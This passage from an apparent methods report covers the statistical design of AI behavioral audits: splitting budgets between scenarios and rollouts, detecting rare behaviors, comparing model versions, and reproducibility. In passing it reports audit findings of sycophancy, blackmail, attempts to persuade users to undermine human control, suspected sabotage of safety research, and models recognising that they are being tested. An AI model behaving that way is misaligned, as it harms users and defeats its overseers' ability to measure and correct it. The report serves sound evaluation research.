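The number of runs an audit needs depends on its purpose. Under the invented variance components from the theory section, 100 rollouts per model are usually enough to tell apart two models whose true scores differ by 1.1 points. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, 100 rollouts are also enough to estimate one model's average to within about half a point. Searching for a behavior that occurs in 1% of conversations takes about 300 rollouts.

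### Ranking models

The invented audit with 20 scenarios, one rollout of each per model and a single grader had a generalizability coefficient of 0.76. Suppose the developer can afford five times as many conversations. They can go into repeating the 20 scenarios or into 80 new ones, and the relative error variances are

20 scenarios, 5 rollouts each: 0.90/20 + 0.20/20 + 1.20/100 + 0.05/1 + 0.40/100 = 0.121

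100 scenarios, 1 rollout each: 0.90/100 + 0.20/100 + 1.20/100 + 0.05/1 + 0.40/100 = 0.077

Both designs average over 100 rollouts, so the last three terms are the same for both. The first two terms, a model's particular reactions to scenarios and wordings, shrink only when the audit adds scenarios.

| Design, per model | Coefficient | Standard error of a difference | True gap found 80% of the time |
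|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 1 rollout each, 1 grader | 0.76 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| 20 scenarios, 5 rollouts each, 1 grader | 0.83 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 100 scenarios, 1 rollout each, 1 grader | 0.89 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| The same, with 3 graders taking turns | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| The same, with 3 graders scoring everything | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.8 |

The standard error of a difference between two models is the square root of twice the error variance. The last column is 2.8 times that standard error. A measured gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but if the true gap is exactly that size, the measured gap will fall short in half of all audits. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

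With a single grader, the model-by-grader term stays at 0.05, so the coefficient can't exceed 0.92 however many scenarios the audit adds. Stanford AIMS Lab uses 0.90 as an example target. To reach it, this audit would need 162 scenarios with one grader, 54 with three graders taking turns, or 49 with three graders each scoring every scenario. Limiting the claim to one named grader would lower the standard error with 100 scenarios from 0.39 to 0.23.

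### Dividing a budget between scenarios and rollouts

New scenarios are the better use of a conversation, but someone may have to write and check them. Suppose each scenario costs a to prepare, each rollout costs b including grading, and M models each have k rollouts of n scenarios. The total cost is n(a + Mkb). The part of the error variance that depends on n and k is

(A + B/k) / n

Here A is the variance that repeating a scenario can't reduce (0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10) and B is the variance that it can (1.20 + 0.40 = 1.60). With a fixed budget, n is proportional to 1/(a + Mkb), so the best k minimizes

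(A + B/k)(a + Mkb) = Aa + BMb + AMbk + Ba/k

Only the last two terms depend on k. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = √[(B/A) × a/(Mb)]

If a scenario costs $20, a rollout costs $1 and the audit compares five models, k is √(1.45 × 4), or 2.4. A budget of $3,000 then allows these designs:

| Rollouts per scenario and model | Scenarios | Error variance, without the grader term |
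|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0190 |
| 3 | 85 | 0.0192 |
| 5 | 66 | 0.0215 |
| 10 | 42 | 0.0300 |

Any number of rollouts per scenario from one to five works about equally well, but ten is clearly wasteful. If a model generates the scenarios at almost no cost, the formula gives a value below 1, so each scenario should have a single rollout. Adding models to the comparison also lowers k, because the cost of preparing each scenario is spread across more models.

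Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested this tradeoff directly in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*. They compared two ways for a language model to search the web before answering a question. Three designs each used about 34 million tokens but divided them differently among questions, search sessions per question and answers per session.

| Questions | Search sessions per question | Answers per session | Standard error (points) |
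|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise, but its advantage over repeated answers disappeared when Ning and colleagues measured cost in dollars instead of tokens. With free searches, the two designs were about equally efficient, and the uncertainty was large enough that either could be better. Providers discount input they have already processed, which probably makes repeated answers cheap. An auditor should therefore use actual prices in the formula.

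Setting the temperature to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison hardly changed (2.38 points, compared with 2.36) because most of the error came from other sources. Lowering the temperature was therefore no substitute for asking more questions.

Repeats become more useful when no new scenarios are available. Messing simulated different ways to spend a budget on 200 MMLU questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on variance components. That plan used new questions until they ran out, then reworded them. At large budgets, the rewording roughly halved the error compared with keeping to one wording. An audit that repeats its scenarios could likewise reword the scenario for each rollout, which would average over wordings at little extra cost.

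The repeats don't have to be spread evenly either. If the claim concerns a fixed set of scenarios, the scenarios whose outcomes vary most should have the most rollouts. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating capabilities, proposes running every question a few times to estimate its standard deviation, then allocating further runs in proportion to that estimate. If half the scenarios fail 50% of the time and the other half 5%, ideal allocation lowers the variance by about 13%. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger gain on a coding benchmark, where its method of dividing 1,100 outputs between tasks and repeats made the median interval 30.6% narrower than uniform random sampling. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that.

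Allocating runs based on a few initial runs is risky in a safety audit. A scenario with a 10% failure rate has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row. If it does, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so the procedure gives it no further runs.

### Estimating a score or a rate

To estimate a model's average score to within h points with 95% confidence, an audit needs about

n = (1.96σ / h)²

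independent rollouts, where σ is the standard deviation of single scores. In *Audit tools of the trade*, DeepSeek's average sycophancy score over 20 rollouts with the GPT-5.6 auditor was 5.70, with an interval from 4.67 to 6.68. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.3. Estimating the average to within half a point would take (1.96 × 2.3 / 0.5)², or about 80 rollouts.

The implied standard deviations for the cells of that study range from about 0.7, where nearly all scores were close to the minimum, to about 3.5. The same precision would take fewer than 10 rollouts in the first case and about 190 in the second. The lower figure is unreliable, because a few high scores can change the standard deviation a great deal.

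All 20 of those rollouts used the same scenario. More of them would give a better estimate of how DeepSeek behaves in that scenario, but not of how sycophantic it is in others.

The invented components show how much this matters. For one model, lasting differences between scenarios and wordings have a variance of 1.50 + 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 2.70, and differences between rollouts of the same scenario, including grading noise, have a variance of 1.60. Leaving aside the grader's overall harshness, 80 rollouts give the following precision for the wider population of scenarios:

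| Arrangement | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 80 rollouts | 1.65 | 1.6 |
| 8 scenarios, 10 rollouts each | 0.60 | 12 |
| 80 scenarios, 1 rollout each | 0.23 | 80 |

The engineers at Indeed express the same limit through ρ, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between inputs. With k runs of each input, the interval's width is √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k] times its width with one run. In this example ρ is 2.70/4.30, or 0.63, so five rollouts per scenario would narrow the interval by 16%, and an unlimited number by only 21%.

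In simulations, the best method tested for computing the interval draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, and keeps all the rollouts of each scenario drawn. It then recalculates the average and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages forms the interval. With 200 scenarios and five rollouts each, 95.2% of these intervals contained the true value.

Taking a majority vote among the runs first gave a very different result, with coverage of 6.7% for three runs and zero for five. A majority vote measures how often a behavior appears in most of the runs, rather than how often it appears in a single conversation. For example, a target with a 30% chance of flattering the user in each conversation does so in most of three conversations only 21.6% of the time. Users have one conversation at a time, so the audit should average the outcomes.

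Intervals that count only variation between reruns of the same tasks are too narrow for claims about other tasks. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, treat its 89 tasks as fixed, and they distinguish the models in four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also counted variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the models, the intervals no longer distinguished the models in any pair.

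For a pass/fail outcome, σ² is p(1 − p). Estimating a failure rate of about 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 rollouts, each from a different scenario. For a rate of about 12%, the same precision takes about 160 rollouts, and a margin of 3 points takes about 450. A 5-point margin is of little use for a rate of 1%, so rare behaviors need a different calculation.

### The payoff from more graders and wordings

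None of these sample sizes accounts for the choice of grader. Messing used his safety experiment to project the precision of 360 designs for estimating the overall share of safe responses. The baseline was 141 responses, each graded once by one model with one wording of the instruction. Using three graders and three wordings would lower the standard error by 49% but require 9 times as many gradings. The full experiment, with three graders, five wordings and eight repetitions, would lower it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many gradings as the baseline. Grading fewer responses with more graders would lower it by 9% without increasing the number of gradings.

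The gains flatten because repetitions reduce a part of the error that is already small. Variation between repeated calls made up about 28% of the variance in single verdicts, but it makes up less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall safe rate, which averages over all the calls. The graders' general tendencies were a negligible source of variance in single verdicts, but they account for 43.8% of the variance in the overall rate because adding more responses doesn't average them out.

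Whether to add graders or responses first depends on whether those tendencies count as error. The main analysis counts them as error, and in it adding graders helps most. A supplementary analysis leaves them out of its formula. In that analysis, doubling the responses would lower the variance by 38.7%, so adding responses comes first. Both analyses favor keeping several graders. Both also concern fixed responses, so they can't be used to determine how many new conversations an audit should run.

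Messing also checked how often ordinary 95% intervals contain the average over all 45 combinations of wording, grader and temperature. He treated each combination as if it were the only one a researcher had used, and computed its interval from the variation between items.

| Experiment | Ordinary intervals that contain the average | Intervals that include all variance components |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93% | 93% |
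| Safety verdicts | 80% | 93% |
| Political ratings | 49% | 93% |

The 45 combinations share the same items and three graders, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 45 independent experiments. They are also measured against the graders' average, which may be wrong.

In a separate simulation, the ordinary interval's coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000, because adding items narrowed the interval around the result of one arbitrary combination of wording, grader and temperature. Messing had made the effects of these three factors similar in size to show the problem clearly, so the exact percentages don't apply to real audits, although coverage still falls as items are added.

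### Detecting a rare behavior

If a behavior occurs in a share p of rollouts, the chance of not seeing it in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

| True rate | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Suppose an audit finds no cases of a behavior in 300 rollouts. If the true rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the audit is good evidence that the rate is below about 1% under the conditions tested. It is only weak evidence that the behavior never occurs. At a true rate of 0.1%, the same audit would find nothing 74% of the time, yet a model with a million conversations a day would show the behavior in about 1,000 of them.

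The result doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1% either. That probability also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the audit. If the previous version showed the behavior in 3% of conversations and the developer changed nothing relevant, 300 clean rollouts are a reason to question whether the audit worked.

The calculation also assumes a grader that catches every case. With a grader that catches 80%, a 1% behavior takes 373 rollouts to detect instead of 299, and zero cases in 300 rule out only rates above about 1.2%. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, an audit of 300 will have about three flags even if the behavior never occurs, so someone has to read the flagged transcripts.

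A clean result can be almost meaningless if the audit repeats a few scenarios. Suppose one scenario in 20 can trigger a behavior, and does so in 20% of its rollouts, for an overall rate of 1%. With 300 different scenarios run once each, the chance of finding nothing is 5%. With 10 scenarios run 30 times each, it is 60%, because the audit will often include no scenario that can trigger the behavior. If it includes one, 30 rollouts are more than enough to find the behavior.

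A single case in 300 rollouts is compatible with any rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%. An audit meant to estimate the rate needs several cases, and therefore several times as many rollouts.

### Comparing two versions

Two versions of a model should be tested on the same scenarios, so that differences in scenario difficulty cancel out. In the invented audit, with 100 scenarios and one named grader, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.23 points if they share the scenarios and 0.29 if each has its own set. Each separate set would need about 60% more scenarios to give the same precision.

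For pass/fail outcomes, McNemar's test uses this pairing. It counts the scenarios where only the old version failed (b) and those where only the new version failed (c). If the versions are equally likely to fail, each scenario with different verdicts is like a fair coin toss, so b should follow a binomial distribution with b + c tosses. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that scenarios with the same verdict for both versions provide no information about which is better.

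*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. A new method solved eight problems that the old one missed and missed one that the old one solved. The chance of a split at least this uneven in nine tosses of a fair coin is 20/512, or 0.039.

The overall failure rates aren't enough to run the test. In both cases below, the old version fails 40 of 100 scenarios and the new one fails 30:

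| Only old version fails | Only new version fails | Same verdict | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 82 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 15 | 60 | 0.15 |

The improvement is the same size in both rows, but in the second row many verdicts changed in both directions, as they would if the conversations varied a lot. Verdicts can also change in both directions when the model stays the same. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran the same 18 flawed items twice on Claude Opus 5, which rejected nine the first time and eight the second. Seven verdicts changed, four in one direction and three in the other, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1.

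If the two versions get different verdicts on a share d of the scenarios, an audit needs roughly 7.8 × d/δ² scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between their failure rates. In the sycophancy reruns by Pulipaka and colleagues, 29% of pairs of rollouts from the same model had different verdicts. With d at 30%, detecting a 10-point change takes about 235 scenarios, and a 5-point change about 940. Without pairing, detecting a change from 50% to 40% would take nearly 390 scenarios for each version.

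McNemar's test requires one pair of verdicts per scenario. Entering five rollouts of each of 100 scenarios as 500 pairs would overstate the evidence, because rollouts of the same scenario aren't independent observations. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tested each harmful or harmless prompt in English and five Indian languages, warns that treating results for the same prompt in different languages as independent understates the standard errors. With several rollouts per scenario, the auditor can calculate each version's failure rate in every scenario, take the difference, and base the standard error on how much those differences vary between scenarios.

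An audit that compares many behaviors also has to allow for the number of tests. Petri has 38 built-in dimensions. If a new version were identical to the old one and the dimensions were independent, at least one would show a significant change at the 5% level 86% of the time. Dividing the threshold by 38 lowers that chance to about 5%, but detecting a given change then takes about twice as many scenarios. Naming a few behaviors in advance as the main outcomes requires fewer scenarios.

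### How large a pilot must be

All of these calculations need variance components, which usually have to come from a pilot. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions, which comes to 450 calls with a single grader. To see how well a small study predicts a large one, he took a subset of his political experiments, with 30 items, three wordings, three graders, three temperatures and five repetitions. The subset would have cost $16, compared with $75 for the full study.

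Estimates from the subset ranked the main components correctly. They predicted the variance of the full study's average to within 5.8% for comparisons between two texts, but underestimated it by 25.5% for ratings. The test was favorable because the subset came from the full study's data. Messing advises treating such projections as accurate to within 20% to 30%.

That margin is too optimistic for components estimated from a few graders or models. Suppose a pilot measures each grader's average harshness perfectly, and harshness follows a normal distribution. The number of graders alone then leaves this much uncertainty about the variance between graders in general:

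| Graders in the pilot | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

The same multiples apply to the variance between models, which is why the coefficient from five models in *Safety Under Scaffolding* was so uncertain.

An interaction is somewhat easier to estimate because each combination of model and grader contributes information. With five models and three graders, an estimate of 0.05 for the model-by-grader component is compatible with true values from about 0.02 to 0.18. For the design with 100 scenarios and one grader, the predicted coefficient could then be from 0.74 to 0.92, even if every other component were known exactly.

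Too few rollouts per scenario also make estimates of variance components unreliable. Ning and colleagues estimated these components from 48 questions, first with two search sessions per question and then with five. The share of variance attributed to questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%, and the share attributed to search sessions rose from 16.5% to 55.0%. A developer relying on the first estimate would have seen little reason to repeat sessions.

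Their predictions of the total error were much better. A pilot with 96 questions predicted the standard errors of the three larger designs to within 4%. A simpler rule was accurate to within 3.5%; it ignored the components and assumed that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. A small pilot is therefore most useful for deciding how many scenarios to add to a design that otherwise stays roughly the same. Deciding between more rollouts and more graders requires a pilot that varies both adequately.

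The pilot should also use models like those in the audit. In Messing's simulations, using variance components from a low-noise model to predict the error for a high-noise model gave a relative error of 55% to 59%, and the reverse gave 127% to 154%. But the recommendation about what to increase first was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time.

A multi-turn audit that runs 30 scenarios three times on each of two models produces 180 conversations. Having five graders score every conversation adds 900 grading calls, which usually cost much less than the conversations. This design would give a usable estimate of rollout variance, a rough estimate of how much graders disagree about particular transcripts, and a very rough estimate of how much they differ in harshness.

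### When stopping early is legitimate

Checking results as they come in and stopping once they look clear makes false findings more likely. If two versions are identical and a researcher tests for a difference after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false finding is 14% instead of 5%. Planning the five tests in advance and requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each brings it back to 5%. Indeed's engineers recommend fixing the number of runs per input before any formal test.

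An auditor who only needs to show that a behavior occurs can stop at the first confirmed case, because later results can't change that finding. But dividing one by the number of rollouts at that point overestimates the rate on average. If the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%. An auditor who wants a rate could continue until the fifth case, at rollout N, and report 4/(N − 1), which is correct on average.

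A pass mark also allows early stopping. If the rules allow at most five failures in 200 rollouts, the audit can stop at the sixth failure because the model has already failed. After 50 straight passes, the audit still has to continue, since six of the remaining 150 rollouts could fail.

Stopping when the interval becomes narrow enough is usually safe for average scores, provided the auditor sets the width and a minimum number of scenarios in advance. Without a minimum, an audit whose first ten transcripts all scored 1 would stop at once, because the estimated standard deviation would be zero. Auditors can also stop for reasons unrelated to the scores, such as when the auditor model's safeguards block the conversations, as long as they report the interruption.

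Adding runs only after an unwelcome result has the same effect as stopping only after a welcome one. If a model's sycophancy score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across whole audits, the lowest of five scores will be about 0.35 points below the model's true average. Messing calculated the gain from this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two answers. If one grader model with one wording replaced the voters, a developer who submitted 27 equally good variants and published only the best would gain 56 rating points. Averaging over three graders and five wordings reduced the gain to 32 points.

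## Published audits and the design of one that outsiders can reproduce

Published audits rarely report variance components, but their designs determine which components a reader could estimate from the raw scores. Petri 2.0 and Bloom differ a great deal in this respect.

### Petri 2.0: many scenarios, one rollout per cell

For the Petri 2.0 results of January 2026, Anthropic ran each target through all 181 scenarios twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each scored every transcript once. This produced 362 transcripts (181 × 2) and 1,086 scores (362 × 3) per target.

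Every target met every scenario, auditor and grader, so an analyst with the raw scores could separate many of the components.

| Source of variance | What the design can show |
|---|---|
| Scenario, and model by scenario | Estimable, but includes the effect of each scenario's single wording |
| Auditor, and model by auditor | Estimable, but from only two auditors |
| Grader, and model by grader | Estimable, but from only three graders |
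| Rollout | Confounded with an auditor's effect on one model in one scenario |
| Grader inconsistency | Confounded with graders' disagreement about particular transcripts |

Suppose a target scores 0.2 in a scenario with Sonnet as auditor and 0.7 with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 may be better at drawing out the behavior in that scenario, or its one conversation may have taken an unusual turn. A second rollout with each auditor would help distinguish these explanations. Repeating 30 of the scenarios this way would add 60 conversations per target, a 17% increase.

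More scenarios would not improve the estimate of the variance between auditors. With only two auditors, the true variance could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate, by the calculation used earlier for pilots. The results are therefore better evidence about these two auditors than about auditors in general.

Anthropic shows 95% intervals but doesn't explain how it computed them, and the method makes a large difference to their width. With the invented variance components from the theory section, treating all 1,086 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.06 points on a ten-point scale. Allowing for correlation between scores that share a scenario or a transcript raises it to 0.14. Also treating the three graders as a sample of graders in general raises it to 0.29. None of these figures includes variation between auditors.

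### Bloom: new scenarios in every repetition

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors. For each model and behavior, they generated three suites of 100 rollouts. The error bars are the standard deviation of the behavior's rate across the three suites.

Bloom can generate different scenarios each time it runs, so its error bars include variation from the choice of scenarios as well as from sampling, the conversation path and inconsistent grading. They don't include variation from changing the auditor or grader, because Claude Opus 4.1 filled every evaluator role. They also leave out the effect of changing the configuration file, which contains the description of the behavior and any example transcripts. Gupta and colleagues advise always citing Bloom's results together with that file.

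The bars extend one standard deviation either side of the average of three suites. If suite rates follow a normal distribution, that range covers the true rate about 77% of the time, and a 95% interval would be about 2.5 times as wide. Bars are expected to be short at rates near 0% or 100%, where chance variation is small.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in individual scenarios. They ran each of 50 scenarios five times, and scores varied most in scenarios whose average score was in the middle of the scale.

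Other experiments by the same team show variation that the error bars leave out. The team compared a normal model with one instructed to grow steadily more cheerful, and changed which model conducted the conversations. The gap was about 1 point with GPT-5 as the auditor and about 6 with the others. The team also ranked four Claude models on self-preferential bias, the tendency to favor options linked to themselves, at four levels of evaluator reasoning effort. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, was 0.38. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so this is little evidence of a stable order, although Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model at nearly every setting. Messing cites the result as a sign that much of the apparent signal in benchmarks is noise, but with only four models it is too imprecise to show that either.

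### Outside audits

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that the UK AI Security Institute built on Petri to test whether models would sabotage safety research. The audit varied four features of the scenarios: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the target itself, and whether the target worked alone. A language model flagged a few cases as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged cases and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms.

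This design provides more information about scenarios than about the other sources of variance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only auditor, and the text gives neither the number of rollouts per scenario nor intervals for the rates. In one comparison, the effect of the auditor's instructions varied by model. After the team removed a line telling the auditor to look for misalignment, refusals rose slightly for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 and fell for Sonnet 4.5.

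Souly and colleagues also had to decide how to count conversations that the auditor had rolled back. Suppose a target says in two branches that it is being tested, the auditor rolls back each time, and the third branch contains no such remark. The rate for that rollout is 0% if only the last branch counts, 67% if the branches are averaged, and 100% if a remark in any branch counts. They report these measures separately, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

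*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much results can depend on where an outsider obtains a model. Agarwal tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with single-turn prompts in two configurations. One used Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and a content filter on. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no such filter.

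| Measure | Moonshot's service | Official weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a test scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the scoring method |
| Honesty score | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

The 95% interval for the 4% blackmail rate, 1.1% to 9.9%, covers only chance variation over 100 rollouts in the first configuration, so it doesn't indicate what rate to expect in the second. The host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed between the two configurations, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. Running the official weights with reasoning on and no filter would have helped separate their effects. Agarwal recommends reporting the spread across configurations instead of one headline rate.

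### Developers' own reports

Developers' audits differ most in how they divide rollouts among scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's method for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 conversations from about 1,150 scenarios, about two per scenario. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 16 scenarios for four behaviors and twenty runs by one auditor model.

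It is unclear whether the Beam audit ran each scenario twenty times or divided twenty runs among a behavior's scenarios. The difference hardly matters for claims about a wider population of scenarios. With four scenarios per behavior and the invented variance components, the standard error is 0.83 points in the first case and 0.87 in the second, because most of the error comes from using only four scenarios. The difference matters more for claims about those four scenarios alone, where the standard errors are 0.14 and 0.28 points.

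| Audit | Scenarios | Auditors | Graders | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0 | 181 | 2 | 3 | 1 per scenario and auditor |
| Bloom | Generated for each suite | 1 | 1 | 3 suites of 100 per behavior |
| UK AI Security Institute | Combinations of four features | 1 | 1, with human review | Not stated |
| Kimi K3, misalignment tests | 3 | None (single-turn) | 2 | 100 per scenario and configuration |
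| Beam | 16 | 1 | 1 | 20, over several scenarios per behavior |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 1,150 | 1 | 1 | About 2 per scenario |

A developer's audit may also describe a slightly different system from the one people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two share weights but have different safeguards, and the alignment findings are for Mythos. For the previous pair, Anthropic reasoned that Fable would be about as aligned as Mythos because the underlying model was the same. But *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that outside testers found a classifier was passing Fable 5's hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 5.1 system card includes a section on how such fallbacks affect the behavioral audit.

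Error bars also exclude any bias from the target's awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

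### Three tests of reproducibility

Calling an audit "reproducible" can mean that outsiders can rescore the stored transcripts, that they can rerun the same configuration, or that they can repeat the audit with new scenarios, auditors and graders. JCGM, the committee on measurement terms, uses "repeatability" for agreement under unchanged conditions and reserves "reproducibility" for agreement when conditions such as the operator and the measuring system change.

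The table applies this to the invented audit with 20 scenarios, one rollout of each and one grader. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between a model's original score and its new one.

| Test | Components it tests | Expected difference (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring with the same grader | Grader inconsistency | At most 0.20 |
| Rescoring with another grader | Grader harshness and disagreement about transcripts | 0.66 |
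| Rerunning the same configuration | Sampling, conversation path and grading noise | 0.40 |
| Repeating with new scenarios and graders | All of these, plus scenarios and wordings | 0.91 |

The last figure would be higher still with a new auditor, since the invented components include no variance between auditors.

A rerun that differs from the original by up to about 0.8 points is therefore consistent with chance and is not a failure to reproduce the audit. In this example, changing the grader moves the score more than rerunning the whole audit does.

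Outsiders should start by rescoring the existing transcripts, which is the cheapest test. If another competent grader scores them very differently, running new conversations won't resolve the disagreement. If the scores agree but a rerun of the audit differs by more than chance would explain, the target's endpoint or the auditor may have changed. If both tests succeed but the result doesn't hold with new scenarios, a new auditor and a new grader, the original result may be correct for the setup it used, but the claim was too broad.

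Gupta and colleagues provide a partial example of the third test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ranked four Claude models on self-preferential bias, and the team got the same order using Bloom with newly generated scenarios. Two random orders of four models would match one time in 24. The replication wasn't fully independent, because the team gave Bloom example transcripts modeled on the original test.

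### A protocol for a reproducible audit

The following steps would let outsiders carry out all three tests.

1. State the claim and the universe of conditions. "The new version is less sycophantic" is too vague. A testable version is that the new version endorses mistaken business plans less often than the old one in English conversations of up to ten turns, whichever competent auditor and grader the audit uses. This makes scenarios, auditors and graders random facets and fixes the language and subject. The auditor should also name the smallest difference that would matter.

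2. Run a pilot. Messing's cheapest design has 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions. Its 180 calls cost less than $1 and can identify the largest variance component, but a multi-turn pilot costs far more. Researchers should read the pilot's transcripts, repair scenarios that don't work, and leave the pilot's scores out of the final result.

3. Fix the design and analysis in advance, in a public document with a date. This should cover the number of scenarios and rollouts, the main outcome, the pass mark, the treatment of rolled-back branches, and the rules for excluding failed conversations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows why the scoring rule belongs in it. Using a keyword search instead of a language model to identify refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

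4. Record versions and settings. The record should include the target's dated name, its provider, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, any known filters and the dates of the runs. It also needs the full instructions and versions of the auditor, grader and audit software. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic and added a check on the auditor's messages, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's likely explanation is that the opportunities had become less obvious and some targets missed them. Comparing scores from before and after the update could make such a target look improved.

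5. Publish the transcripts and raw scores, with one row for each grader's score of each transcript. Failed, blocked and excluded conversations belong in the file too. Where transcripts contain dangerous instructions, the auditor can publish the scores and give qualified researchers access to the text. A check for missing files is worthwhile. Agarwal's audit describes all its logs as public, but also notes that the answers of Kimi K3 to individual questions in two knowledge tests are not in the public collection.

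6. Report the variance components with intervals, and say which sources of variation each interval includes. For anything the audit held fixed, such as a single auditor, the report should say so and limit the claim accordingly.

A registered plan can still be flawed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* registered a set of sycophancy questions that turned out not to test sycophancy or any other safety property. The study added a new benchmark in a dated addendum and kept the old questions as a control, so readers can see what changed. It also reran its main analysis under 18 combinations of analytic choices and a broader analysis under 384. Because Claude Opus 4.6 was both a target and the main model used to build the software, the study released its code and called for another team to replicate the work with software built using a different model.

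### Publishing the best of ten

A plan made in advance also protects against selective reporting. A developer can try several prompts, graders or model checkpoints in private and publish the most favorable result. If K attempts differ only by chance, with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from publishing the best is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where each Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

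Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations, using the variance components from his experiment with political ratings. The best result was on average 0.26 points above the true value on a scale from 1 to 5. This implies a σ of about 0.17, so picking the better of just two attempts would add about 0.1 points. Even if the developer reports every number truthfully, readers can't tell from the usual confidence interval around the published score that there were nine other attempts.

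| Scores averaged for each attempt | Reduction in the developer's gain |
|---|---|
| Eight wordings, one grader | 12% |
| One wording, three graders | 30% |
| Five wordings, three graders | 46% |

Adding graders helps most here because differences in their general harshness make up 73% of the variance the developer can exploit. Averaging their scores reduces the developer's gain but does not remove it. In Messing's safety experiment, the gain was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of it came from components other than grader harshness, so the best defense depends on the audit.

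The problem could be larger in a small behavioral audit. The invented audit with 20 scenarios had an absolute standard error of 0.64 points. A developer who ran ten such audits, each with new scenarios and a new grader, could expect the most favorable result to understate the model's sycophancy by about one point. Requiring developers to register every audit publicly before running it would reveal the other nine. If outsiders repeated the audit, their score would also tend to be closer to the true value.

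### Fixed public scenarios or held-out ones

A fixed public configuration makes models easy to compare. Every model gets the same scenarios, outsiders can inspect them, and a rerun years later still tests the same thing. For single-turn tests, Bloom has a mode that sends identical prompts to every target.

Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or by accident. Gupta and colleagues warn that models may recognize Bloom's scenarios more easily if the scenarios enter future training data. If the grader is biased, every rerun of a fixed configuration will repeat that bias.

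New scenarios reduce the first problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Petri with an auditor instructed to invent a new scenario for each audit instead of reusing a known template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and grader, so any blind spot it had remained even though the scenarios varied. New scenarios also add noise to comparisons between targets unless every target receives the same ones.

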